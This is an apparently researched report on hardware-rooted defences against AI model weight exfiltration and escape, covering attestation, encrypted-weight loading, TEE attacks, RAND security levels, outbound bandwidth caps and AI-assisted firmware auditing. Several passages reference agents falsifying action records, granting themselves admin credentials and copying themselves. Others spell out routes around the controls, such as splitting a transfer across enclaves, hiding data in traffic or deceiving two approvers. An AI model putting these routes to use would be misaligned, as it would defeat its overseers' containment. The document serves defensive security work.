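Stricter permissions would help in this example, but they are hard to get right for an agent that takes many steps. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that a series of individually permitted steps can add up to something nobody approved.

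Knowing which model is running can still be useful. If a developer has tested one version of a model thoroughly, attestation can show that this version is the one in use and that its safety filter is still in place. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes this for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. An auditor could confirm which model and scoring rules an agency used without seeing either. But Bicakci says that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

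Researchers have also tried to link a model's identity to evidence about its behaviour. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) reports that several groups have used trusted execution environments to certify a model's results on tests of performance, fairness or safety. A verifier could then require both the right hash and a good test result. This is an improvement, but a certified score only shows how the model behaved during the test. The agents in July 2026 behaved badly partly because impossible exercises and a shared server created an unusual situation that an ordinary safety test might not include.

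*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) notes that many ordinary set-ups measure the start-up software but not the model's weights. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a more complete system, Omega, which measures the agent's code, the model and any add-on weights, and obtains an attestation report from the GPU. Even then, these measurements show what the machine loaded, not how it produced a particular answer. *VET Your Agent* (2025) warns that a malicious host could still substitute programs or forge outputs under ordinary TPM attestation. *AI Identity* (2026) mentions a separate technique, SVIP, for showing that a specific model produced a specific output.

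### Attesting what an agent does

Some researchers now want to attest an agent's actions as well as its software. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a system called AEGIS for the large computers that scientists share. They worry mainly about outsiders who hijack a legitimate agent by hiding instructions in its data. Such an agent has valid credentials, and existing defences check "identity, but not intent".

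AEGIS gives each agent a profile of what its task requires, covering files, network destinations, tools, running time and the movement of data between projects. A monitoring program on each machine watches the agent's requests to the kernel and sends signed evidence to a central verifier. If the agent breaks a rule, the verifier can have the cluster's scheduling software slow it down, suspend it or end its job. The verifier also compares agents with one another and raises an alert if one writes to a file that another soon reads.

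Li and colleagues ran AEGIS on real hardware. It detected all four kinds of attack they had implemented, with a median delay of under a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tried. These are good results, but the team chose both the attacks and the legitimate work. The rules alone detected 75% of attacks. Detecting the rest required a list of known attack patterns, an approach they criticise elsewhere in the paper because attackers can disguise what they do.

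The method would apply equally to a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, since AEGIS checks actions regardless of who prompted them. Its comparison of agents might have revealed the shared message boards of July 2026. But a rule about network destinations would have allowed the connections to the package server, because OpenAI's agents had permission to contact it, although a limit on data might have caught the heavy traffic. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not start with administrator rights. An agent that gained them might be able to interfere with the monitoring program, and the verifier would then have to treat missing or late evidence as a warning.

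Sokolov ties a record of each action an agent takes to the state of the machine. The agent's software writes a signed record of what it did, who authorised it and what happened. The TPM then signs a hash of the outcome together with the machine's measurements. In a small experiment, the verifier accepted a good record, flagged a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old quote and a forged outcome. The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM and a made-up number in place of the model's hash, so it shows that the procedure can work, but not how secure it would be on a real machine.

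This would make it difficult to rewrite a record afterwards, but it would not ensure that the record was true when the software wrote it. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* makes the general point that a genuine TPM signature does not show whether the recorded outcome occurred. METR found OpenAI agents falsifying some recorded results of their own actions, and a TPM would sign a false result just as it would sign a true one.

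### A trial with a commercial model

The most substantial recent trial on real hardware had a different purpose, which was to keep a model's weights secret from its evaluators and their questions secret from its developer. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions. They used a rented Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, both running as trusted execution environments. Each party was supposed to check a signed report of the machine's software before sending anything to it.

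The trial worked, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intended. Google's software for running the model included proprietary parts that they could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce every build of the operating system, because the process uses private signing keys. Google supplied both the model and the computer, and its own service verified the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues disclose these limitations and plan to address them.

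Trask and colleagues also speculate that such a system could help test dangerous models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. The measurements they describe would not ensure this, because the machine takes them as it loads each layer of software. Trask and colleagues warn that an administrator who can log in could change the code after the machine has issued its signed hash, and a model with similar access could presumably do the same. To stop it, the machine would have to keep measuring its software and shut down when something changed. Even that would not help if the model left the software alone and misused its tools.

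### Machines that nobody checks

Attestation restrains a machine only if the machine needs something from a relying party. An agent that copies an openly available model to a hacked server, as in Palisade Research's experiment, doesn't need to join an approved network or obtain a key. The server's TPM may hold an accurate record of its start-up, but no one requests it.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that forces a machine to restart unless the timer regularly receives fresh evidence that the machine is healthy. They propose it as a defence against malware that keeps control of machines by preventing them from restarting. It could also interrupt a copied model if the verifier recognised the copy as unapproved. But somebody has to install the timer beforehand, and a machine that an accomplice rents or buys for the model is unlikely to have one.

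A developer has more influence if the weights cannot be used without its approval. In a May 2026 draft, Bartock and colleagues describe a prototype of this on a cloud machine with a trusted execution environment. They start the protected machine, set up a service to verify it, and write a policy for what a verified machine may receive. The machine then proves its state, gets the key to an encrypted AI model, and uses the model to analyse sample health data. A machine that fails the check gets no key, so it cannot use a copy of the encrypted file. But a model that escapes with an unencrypted copy of its weights does not need the key.

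## Weights that only approved hardware can decrypt, and limits on what can leave

A developer can try to stop a model from escaping with a decrypted copy of its weights by keeping decrypted weights inside approved hardware and limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Encryption works well against a thief who copies a stored file or reads a server's memory. It works less well against approved software that misuses its access to the weights, which matters because the model runs inside that software. A limit on outgoing data gives some protection in that case, because it applies to whatever program is sending the data.

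### From storage to the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to serve a model to users while its weights stay encrypted everywhere outside a trusted execution environment. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. The paper is a reference design with a list of risks, and it doesn't describe a system that Anthropic runs. In outline, the design works like this:

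1. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a key management service. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A server starts a small program, the loader, inside a trusted execution environment and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The loader makes a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation report that covers the loader's hash and the temporary public key.
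4. The key service checks the report against the developer's policy. If the report passes, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it to the loader.
5. The loader decrypts the weights and runs the model, taking in users' requests and sending out answers.

The rest of the server relays messages between the loader and the key service, but it can't read the data key because only the loader has the temporary private key. Even an intruder with full control of the server's operating system should find only encrypted weights, in storage and in memory. OpenAI's agents gained that level of control on one machine in July 2026.

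Training usually leaves an unencrypted copy of the weights. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted version is ready, unless the training took place inside a trusted execution environment. When the developer retires a loader because of a security flaw, it must also revoke that loader's access to the key, or an attacker could use the old loader to get at the weights. Old signed bootloaders pose a similar problem under Secure Boot, but this one is easier to fix because the developer only has to change the policy of its own key service.

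Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including any already stolen, as long as the key never leaked and the encryption holds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may store encrypted weights for years in the hope of decrypting them later.

Accelerators complicate the design because they are separate from the main processor. In one arrangement, the processor's trusted execution environment decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them for a second protected environment on the accelerator. In another, only the accelerator can get the key, and the rest of the server passes along data it can't read. The second leaves much less to attack. However, Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs still rely on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and check code.

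### Who has to trust whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three parties: the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the company that provides the computers. Each treats the other two as possible thieves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also assume that an attacker may control everything outside the trusted execution environment, including the server's operating system and the cloud storage.

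NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the roles more finely. Its main parties are as follows.

| Party | What the others rely on it to do | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer | Decide which data may enter and how long to keep it | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
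| Platform operator | Keep the machines available and start them correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Apply the release policy and keep an audit record | Control of the servers, by default |

The platform operator can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the machine. NVIDIA lists this as a limitation, since customers want a reliable service. But it helps anyone trying to contain a model, because the operator can shut the machine down without seeing inside the protected area.

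Both designs are meant to keep outside people and software from reaching what is inside. Neither treats the model as a party that could misbehave, and a model that did would already be inside.

### A model inside the protected area

The weights have to be decrypted wherever the model runs. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it is not yet fast enough for AI models.

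A model normally can't read its own weights, just as people can't read a list of the connections in their own brains. The software that runs the model multiplies the user's input by the weights to produce text. To get the weights out, the model would need a program that can read them and send them elsewhere.

The serving software is one such program. It must read the weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it must use them only as inference requires. But it may have flaws, and their list of ways an attacker could take it over includes errors in how it handles incoming data. NVIDIA explicitly says its design does not protect against vulnerable serving software. Attestation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the flawed program would have the approved hash.

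A developer might also let a model write code for fine-tuning a model or studying how it works internally, which requires direct access to the weights. If an automatic service signs that code, the key service will release the decryption key to it, as intended.

Finally, an agent could go after the key service. Its vulnerability depends on where the developer puts it:

- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account, edits the release policy and decrypts the weights without using the approved loader at all.
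- The developer can run a key service on its own machine, which keeps the policy out of the cloud account. It then has to build the service securely, and mistakes in checking attestation reports could be serious.
- The key service can run inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. This is harder to engineer, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

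The first of these risks is realistic for AI agents, since OpenAI's agents made administrator credentials for themselves in July 2026. An administrator's password should therefore not be enough to change a release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. A server may load a model once and then run it for weeks, so this should rarely disrupt normal work, and a request at any other time would be easy to notice.

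A stricter proposal for models with dangerous capabilities is that even the developer might have no direct access to the weights, from the start of training onwards. This would also deny direct access to an agent that had taken over an employee's account. The drawback is that researchers could work with the weights only through pre-approved code.

### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

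In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat trusted execution environments with cheap hardware. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University.

The Battering RAM board cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) prices the equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks work only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail therefore affects the latest protected virtual machines from Intel and AMD.

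TEE.fail's most serious result was extracting attestation keys, the private keys a processor uses to sign its reports. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and a key service that accepted the forged report would send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers say they took keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The attack also undermines Nvidia's GPUs, because their attestation relies on the main processor's protected virtual machine.

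Neither chip maker treated this as a flaw it had to fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. However, AMD says in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that it began releasing fixes in December 2025 for another attack that needs physical access, which it also considers out of scope.

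The companies' position is consistent with their published threat models, which excluded physical attacks from the start. But customers often buy this technology so that they don't have to trust the people who run the data centre. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware, and says the attack would leave no trace. Its researchers say the weakness is in the hardware's design and can't easily be fixed. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, and said software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

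These attacks are much more useful to a thief who can open the server than to a model acting over a network, because a model can't install a circuit board without a person's help. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). In a developer's own guarded data centre, a model would need an accomplice among the few people who can reach the machines.

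The forged reports are an exception, because someone could extract a key in one place and use it to forge reports to a key service elsewhere. A developer can limit this risk by releasing the weights only to machines on its own list, not to every genuine Intel or AMD processor.

A model is more likely to benefit from flaws that need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed such a flaw, called Fabricked, in AMD's protected virtual machines. Tom's Hardware reports that it gave a malicious cloud host full access to supposedly protected memory and let the host forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the effect more narrowly, as a possible loss of integrity, and rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, which an ordinary cloud customer doesn't have, but an agent that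 had taken over a developer's own servers might.

AMD released firmware fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, months before the disclosure. It also lists the firmware versions that a patched processor should report, so a service that releases decryption keys can refuse machines with older versions.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the attackers a developer can withstand. According to a talk by Thiergart (*Security*, 2025), level 1 (SL1) is enough against amateurs, and SL3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. SL5 is for a developer that is a priority target of a state's hackers. RAND has since renamed the levels "weight security levels" to distinguish them from a separate scale for protecting research secrets.

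For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends trusted execution environments where they are available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND asks for protection against physical attacks, a key generated and stored inside the environment, and signed code that has been audited for leaks. Processors whose makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks can't meet the first requirement alone, so the building and its guards have to provide that protection.

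In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were between finishing SL2 and solidly at SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. This was her impression from working with the companies, which don't publish such ratings, and it is now a year and a half old.

### What the SL5 draft adds

In a March 2026 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues try to turn SL5 into specific requirements. The draft is meant to defend against roughly a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It has no measures specific to models that try to exfiltrate themselves, so any protection it offers against them would have to come from its general measures.

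The draft's rule that only tested and signed code may run in a weight enclave would probably hinder an AI agent, especially as the draft also bans interactive coding there. Agents usually work by trying commands and seeing what happens, which they could not do next to the weights. Each attempt would have to go through the signing process and would leave a record.

Each accelerator would also check signatures and run only signed code, including the small programs that carry out individual calculations. It would have its own root of trust, an identity key from the factory, and protected memory that the rest of the server could not read even with administrator rights. Accelerators would authenticate one another before exchanging data and encrypt everything they sent between chips. Thiergart and colleagues also want tamper protection around the processing cores, where data has to be unencrypted,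 and suggest that a chip might erase its secrets if someone tries to open it.

Signing individual programs doesn't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks. For example, one signed program might move data around in memory and another might prepare results for sending. Each is harmless alone, but run in the wrong order they might send out weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no defence against this. One possible remedy is firmware that accepts only approved sequences of operations, which researchers have demonstrated in a system called Ascend-CC. Another is to combine the operations into a few larger programs and verify that these can't leak data. Whether either would work for training and research is an open question, according to the draft. Like allow-listing, both are easier to apply to a model that only answers questions.

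### How long the weights take to leave

As a last line of defence, the draft proposes hardware at the edge of each weight enclave that would cap the rate at which data can leave, even if the other defences failed. An agent with administrator rights could change a limit set in software, but it should not be able to change one built into separate equipment.

The minimum time for a theft follows from the size of the file:

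time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. With a limit of one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 8 million seconds to transfer, or about 93 days.

The largest models in mid-2025 had hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The table assumes two bytes per weight, or half a byte after compression.

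| Model | File size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 54 GB | 5 days | 72 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 500 billion weights, half a byte each | 250 GB | 23 days | 5.6 hours | 3.3 minutes |
| 500 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 1 TB | 93 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 3 trillion weights, 2 bytes each | 6 TB | 556 days | 5.6 days | 80 minutes |

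A thief who can compress the weights inside the enclave can get them out in a quarter of the time, which is another reason to control what runs there. Any practical limit on output gives small models little protection. The 27-billion-weight model in the table is the same size as the Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade Research's experiment.

These are minimum times, because they assume the thief can use the whole connection. If legitimate answers fill most of it and the thief can hide stolen data in only 1% of the traffic, stealing a terabyte takes about 25 years. The cap holds even if nobody notices the hidden data.

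However, the cap applies to each enclave separately. If a thief controls ten enclaves that hold the same model, each can send a different tenth of the file, which cuts the time needed from 93 days to about nine. The developer has to set the limits based on the total that all the enclaves can send.

A delay also helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it in time. OpenAI's agents had internet access for about five days in July 2026 before Hugging Face cut them off. At one megabit per second, five days is enough to send 54 gigabytes, or about 5% of a one-terabyte model. But one incident that Anthropic found in its own records had gone unnoticed from April to late July, which is about as long as it would take to send the full terabyte. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine the cap with monitoring of how much data leaves and what the traffic looks like.

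The cap does not protect small secrets. A megabyte of text or code, which could describe a new training method in detail, gets through in eight seconds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that such knowledge can leak through low-bandwidth channels, even conversations, whereas developers can keep weights on a few secured servers. A model that leaked its developer's methods could do the developer a lot of damage, but it would not have copied itself, since the recipient would still need the computing power and data to train a new model.

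### What the limit costs

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and say that a developer needs other controls if they are not. The assumption is probably true for a model that a laboratory uses internally, but not for one with a very large public audience.

A token, the unit of text that models produce, is about four characters of English, or 32 bits. One megabit per second can therefore carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 simultaneous users, whether people or agents, at 50 tokens a second each. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte file could leave in under an hour and a half. Splitting the service among 100 enclaves would slow a theft through any one of them to nearly six days, but a thief who controlled all 100 could still take the file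 in under an hour and a half.

The draft suggests that a laboratory could send less out of the enclave by processing results inside it and releasing only summaries, or by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. It doesn't mention that if the reasoning stays inside, any system that monitors it would have to run there too, and would be another program to test and sign. OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat of the July 2026 incident relies partly on this kind of monitoring.

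The limit most affects training across several sites. The sites have to exchange gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per correction, one full exchange is two terabytes, which would take 185 days at one megabit per second. Sites normally make such exchanges far more often than once a day. Under the draft, anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying the corrections between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative and concede that training across sites may prove infeasible.

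Physical media can also bypass the cap. A model would need people to carry the drives, and the draft calls for two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on weights. The model would therefore have to deceive both of them or disguise the transfer as routine.

### Who uses such limits

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had introduced limits of this kind, along with more than 100 other security controls. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and describes them as more experimental than the company's other measures. Anthropic expected eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It didn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for Claude.

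Anthropic says an early benefit of introducing the limits was that it had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It also described the limits as a step towards possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection.

Another of the controls may be as effective against a model acting with stolen credentials. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. An agent that has stolen the employee's password still can't touch the physical key.

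Anthropic designed the 2025 measures mainly to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It left sophisticated insiders out of scope, including anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. An AI agent that helps run those systems would have the same kind of access, so the measures would probably not have been enough to stop one that tried to copy its own weights out.

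By March 2026 the stricter version was still a proposal. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but it states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data and does not settle whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but warn that chip makers need years to add the hardware features SL5 requires.

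## Flaws in the roots of trust, and AI systems that find or rule out such flaws

Secure boot, attestation and the controlled release of encrypted weights can all fail if the root of trust has a flaw. AI models can now find many such flaws for tens or hundreds of dollars, and can write proofs that some kinds of flaw are absent. These abilities help defenders most with chips that haven't been manufactured yet, and much less with machines already in use, because firmware fixes take so long to reach them.

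### What a root of trust contains

A root of trust can be a separate chip or a block inside a larger one. OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a separate chip, and OpenTitan hardware ships in Chromebooks. Caliptra is a block for the large chips in data centres. Both designs are open, so anyone can read their source code. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work.

Each begins with start-up code that the factory fixes in the silicon. This code checks the next stage's signature against a permanent public key. In Earl Grey, the next stage is code that the chip's maker can update. It checks the owner's firmware and limits what that firmware can do to the chip's most sensitive parts.

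The root of trust also gives the device an identity. Caliptra does this with a standard called DICE, which starts from a secret unique to each chip. In outline:

stage secret = F(device secret, hash of the firmware)

The function F mixes the two inputs, and the chip derives its attestation keys from the result. Altered firmware therefore gets different keys and can't sign reports as if it were the original.

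As with a TPM, Caliptra's keys stay inside it, and the rest of the server can only send it commands, such as a request for a signed report. Its main firmware accepts more than 100 commands and has to check whether each caller is entitled to the one it sends. In 2026 Caliptra's developers disclosed that the firmware skipped this check for some commands, which could have let an unprivileged part of the chip disrupt the root of trust or access restricted memory. They have since fixed the flaw.

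Both designs also defend against someone who physically disturbs the chip to make it miscalculate. OpenTitan's code repeats some checks, and stores "true" and "false" as 1,849 and 468 instead of 1 and 0. Those numbers differ in eight binary digits, so flipping one digit can't turn a refusal into an acceptance.

### Flaws in silicon

Developers can fix flaws in the permanent start-up code or the circuit design for the next batch of chips, but not in chips they have already sold. MacDonald and colleagues cite such flaws in Apple devices and the Nintendo Switch.

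A mistake in the permanent code of a root of trust affects every chip of the same design, so an operator with 20,000 accelerators of that design would have the flaw in all of them. The operator may be able to block access to the flaw, for example by restricting which software can send commands to the chip. It could also stop accepting attestation reports from that type of chip, but this would shut out every healthy machine that uses the chip along with any compromised ones.

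An update can fix flaws in the later, replaceable stages, so they are less serious than flaws in the permanent code, which developers need to find before manufacturing starts.

### Bootloaders, kernels and server firmware

In early 2025 Microsoft used its Security Copilot assistant to help search for flaws in bootloaders. Its researchers asked the assistant for the five most pressing problems in one part of GRUB 2, the usual Linux bootloader. Three were false alarms, one was real but not exploitable, and one was a vulnerability. The researchers then had the assistant look for similar mistakes elsewhere, including in other projects that had copied GRUB 2's code.

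The project found 20 flaws, 11 of them in GRUB 2 and the rest in two bootloaders for embedded devices, U-Boot (four) and Barebox (five). Attackers could have used the GRUB 2 flaws to bypass Secure Boot, but would probably have needed physical access to exploit the others. The maintainers released fixes on 18 and 19 February 2025. Microsoft estimates that the assistant saved about a week of work. Its researchers also used conventional testing tools and read much of the code themselves, so this was still mainly a human effort.

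By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement does not mention firmware. Its closest example is a set of Linux kernel flaws, since fixed by the maintainers, that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Such flaws weaken any attestation that continues after start-up, because it depends on the kernel.

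Much firmware is closed source, but that is less of an obstacle to finding flaws than it used to be. Mythos Preview also found flaws in closed-source programs by working backwards from the finished software, according to a daily.dev summary of Anthropic's technical post. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks as a step change over earlier frontier models.

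In November, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described a flaw that an internal research model had found in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The flaw is in the code that lets a machine boot over a network. Google's researchers used the flaw to bypass Secure Boot in the laboratory, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026).

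The mistake dates from April 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had since revised the code four times, and that security auditors and automated tests had both missed the problem. Google's AI system found it in May 2026, and Anthropic's model found it independently in early September. Two discoveries within about four months, after 18 years with none made public, suggest that attackers with similar models could have found it too.

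A hardware root of trust would not have rejected the flawed firmware, because it was genuine and properly signed. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.5 out of 10. The flaw exposes machines that start over a network, including servers during a network reinstallation of their operating systems, so an operator that cleans up after intrusions this way should update the firmware first. ThreatRoundup knew of no attacks by 2 December, although exploit code was already public.

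### Mjolnir

MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that looks for flaws in roots of trust. Ordinary automated tools mostly detect flaws by watching for crashes, but a root of trust doesn't crash when it accepts a command from the wrong caller. To recognise this flaw, an agent needs information about which callers the chip is supposed to trust. It also has to identify which oddities are deliberate, or it will report OpenTitan's repeated checks as pointless code.

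Mjolnir divides the work as follows:

1. One agent studies the whole project and summarises its design, including safeguards that might look like mistakes. It answers the other agents' questions later.
2. Other agents each examine one source file and report possible flaws.
3. Another agent merges duplicate reports.
4. A sceptical reviewer rejects reports that the source code and the project's security assumptions don't support.
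5. A further agent tries to demonstrate each remaining flaw in the project's own test software, without changing the code under test. The reviewer then checks the demonstration.

Every agent except the one that reads outside reports also receives a description, at most 90 lines long, of the project's security assumptions. The demonstrations run on development machines, not on real chips.

The researchers examined about 72,000 lines of code from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open-source project for chips that check the firmware of a server's other parts. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap Google model. For this comparison, they scanned the Caliptra main firmware three times and everything else once.

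| Code examined | Reports left after review | Confirmed as flaws | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra: main firmware | 24 in three scans | 24 | $180 |
| Caliptra: control-unit start-up code and protocols | 10 | 9 | $114 |
| Caliptra: code that derives identities for other components | 0 | 0 | $39 |
| OpenTitan: first replaceable start-up stage | 3 | 3 | $47 |
| OpenTitan: Earl Grey's circuit design | 5 | 5 | $146 |
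| OpenPRoT: platform services | 11 | 10 | $60 |

One scan of everything therefore cost about $590. Scans of Caliptra's main firmware with two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5, added 13 confirmed reports, for a total of 64.

There are fewer than 64 separate flaws, because repeated scans of Caliptra's main firmware often reported the same ones. The 24 reports from Gemini 3.8 Flash cover about 16 different issues. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details while the projects prepare fixes, so it is unclear whether any of the flaws are in chips already sold.

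Mjolnir's perfect score on Caliptra's main firmware depends on counting disputed reports as real. Caliptra's maintainers judged the reports without knowing which system had produced them, and when more than one maintainer judged the same report, they agreed only about half the time. One maintainer gave much more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own, and less to missing safeguards. The researchers settled the disputes themselves and counted six disputed Mjolnir reports as real. If all six were false alarms, the score would fall from 100% to 75%. The simpler AI systems used for comparison scored between 67% and 79%, though a stricter rule would probably have lowered those scores too.

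A test on 34 known flaws in Caliptra, all fixed after the Gemini models' training data ended, gives a better idea of what Mjolnir misses. Mjolnir found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 7 and 12 for the best simple system. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mjolnir's agents had noticed 18, but the sceptical reviewer wrongly dismissed 8 of them. A scan that finds nothing, like the one of Caliptra's identity code, is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

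Mjolnir's extra accuracy is also expensive. A simple scan of Caliptra's main firmware cost about $4, so a developer could run roughly 40 for the price of one Mjolnir scan with the same model. MacDonald and colleagues did not test whether 40 simple scans would have found more. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find flaws that don't cause crashes, and reports that the simplest worked best. But the many false alarms from simple scans take up maintainers' time, which probably costs more than the computing.

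Three root-of-trust projects now run Mjolnir on proposed changes, and it examined more than 800 of them in four months. This is probably its most valuable use, since a developer can correct a mistake found before manufacture with just an edit. Open designs also let outsiders run such checks. Attackers can read the same code, but keeping source closed is becoming a poor way to hide flaws from them anyway.

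Mjolnir assumes that the code it examines does not contain hidden instructions meant to mislead its agents. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for changes from untrusted contributors, and say human review must continue. A laboratory whose own models write firmware would also need people to review the models' code.

### What a proof covers

A search can find flaws but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can rule out a precisely stated kind of flaw. Someone writes down a property that the program should have and constructs a mathematical proof that the program always has it. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. Such proofs used to take years of expert work.

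Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every possible input, while fuzz tests can try only a tiny fraction of them, since even a 100-byte input has about 10^240 possible values.

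EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes. That rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of the programs' built-in checks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs during this work.

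Nobody could read 180 million lines, but a proof checker makes that unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, and that the checker is small and itself verified. People can therefore rely on a proof without trusting the AI model that wrote it, though they still have to rely on several other things.

The first difficulty is choosing which property to prove. Of the 34 known Caliptra flaws, 15 involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or values that could change between a check and their use. A program with such a flaw may never crash, so a proof like those for the 239 test programs might not rule it out. Someone would have to state and prove a stronger property, such as "only privileged callers can use this command". If the stated property leaves out a command, the proof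 will still be valid but won't rule out a flaw in that command.

Stronger proofs are possible. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. MacDonald and colleagues cite DICE*, a 2021 project that produced a formally verified version of the measured boot process behind Caliptra's device identities.

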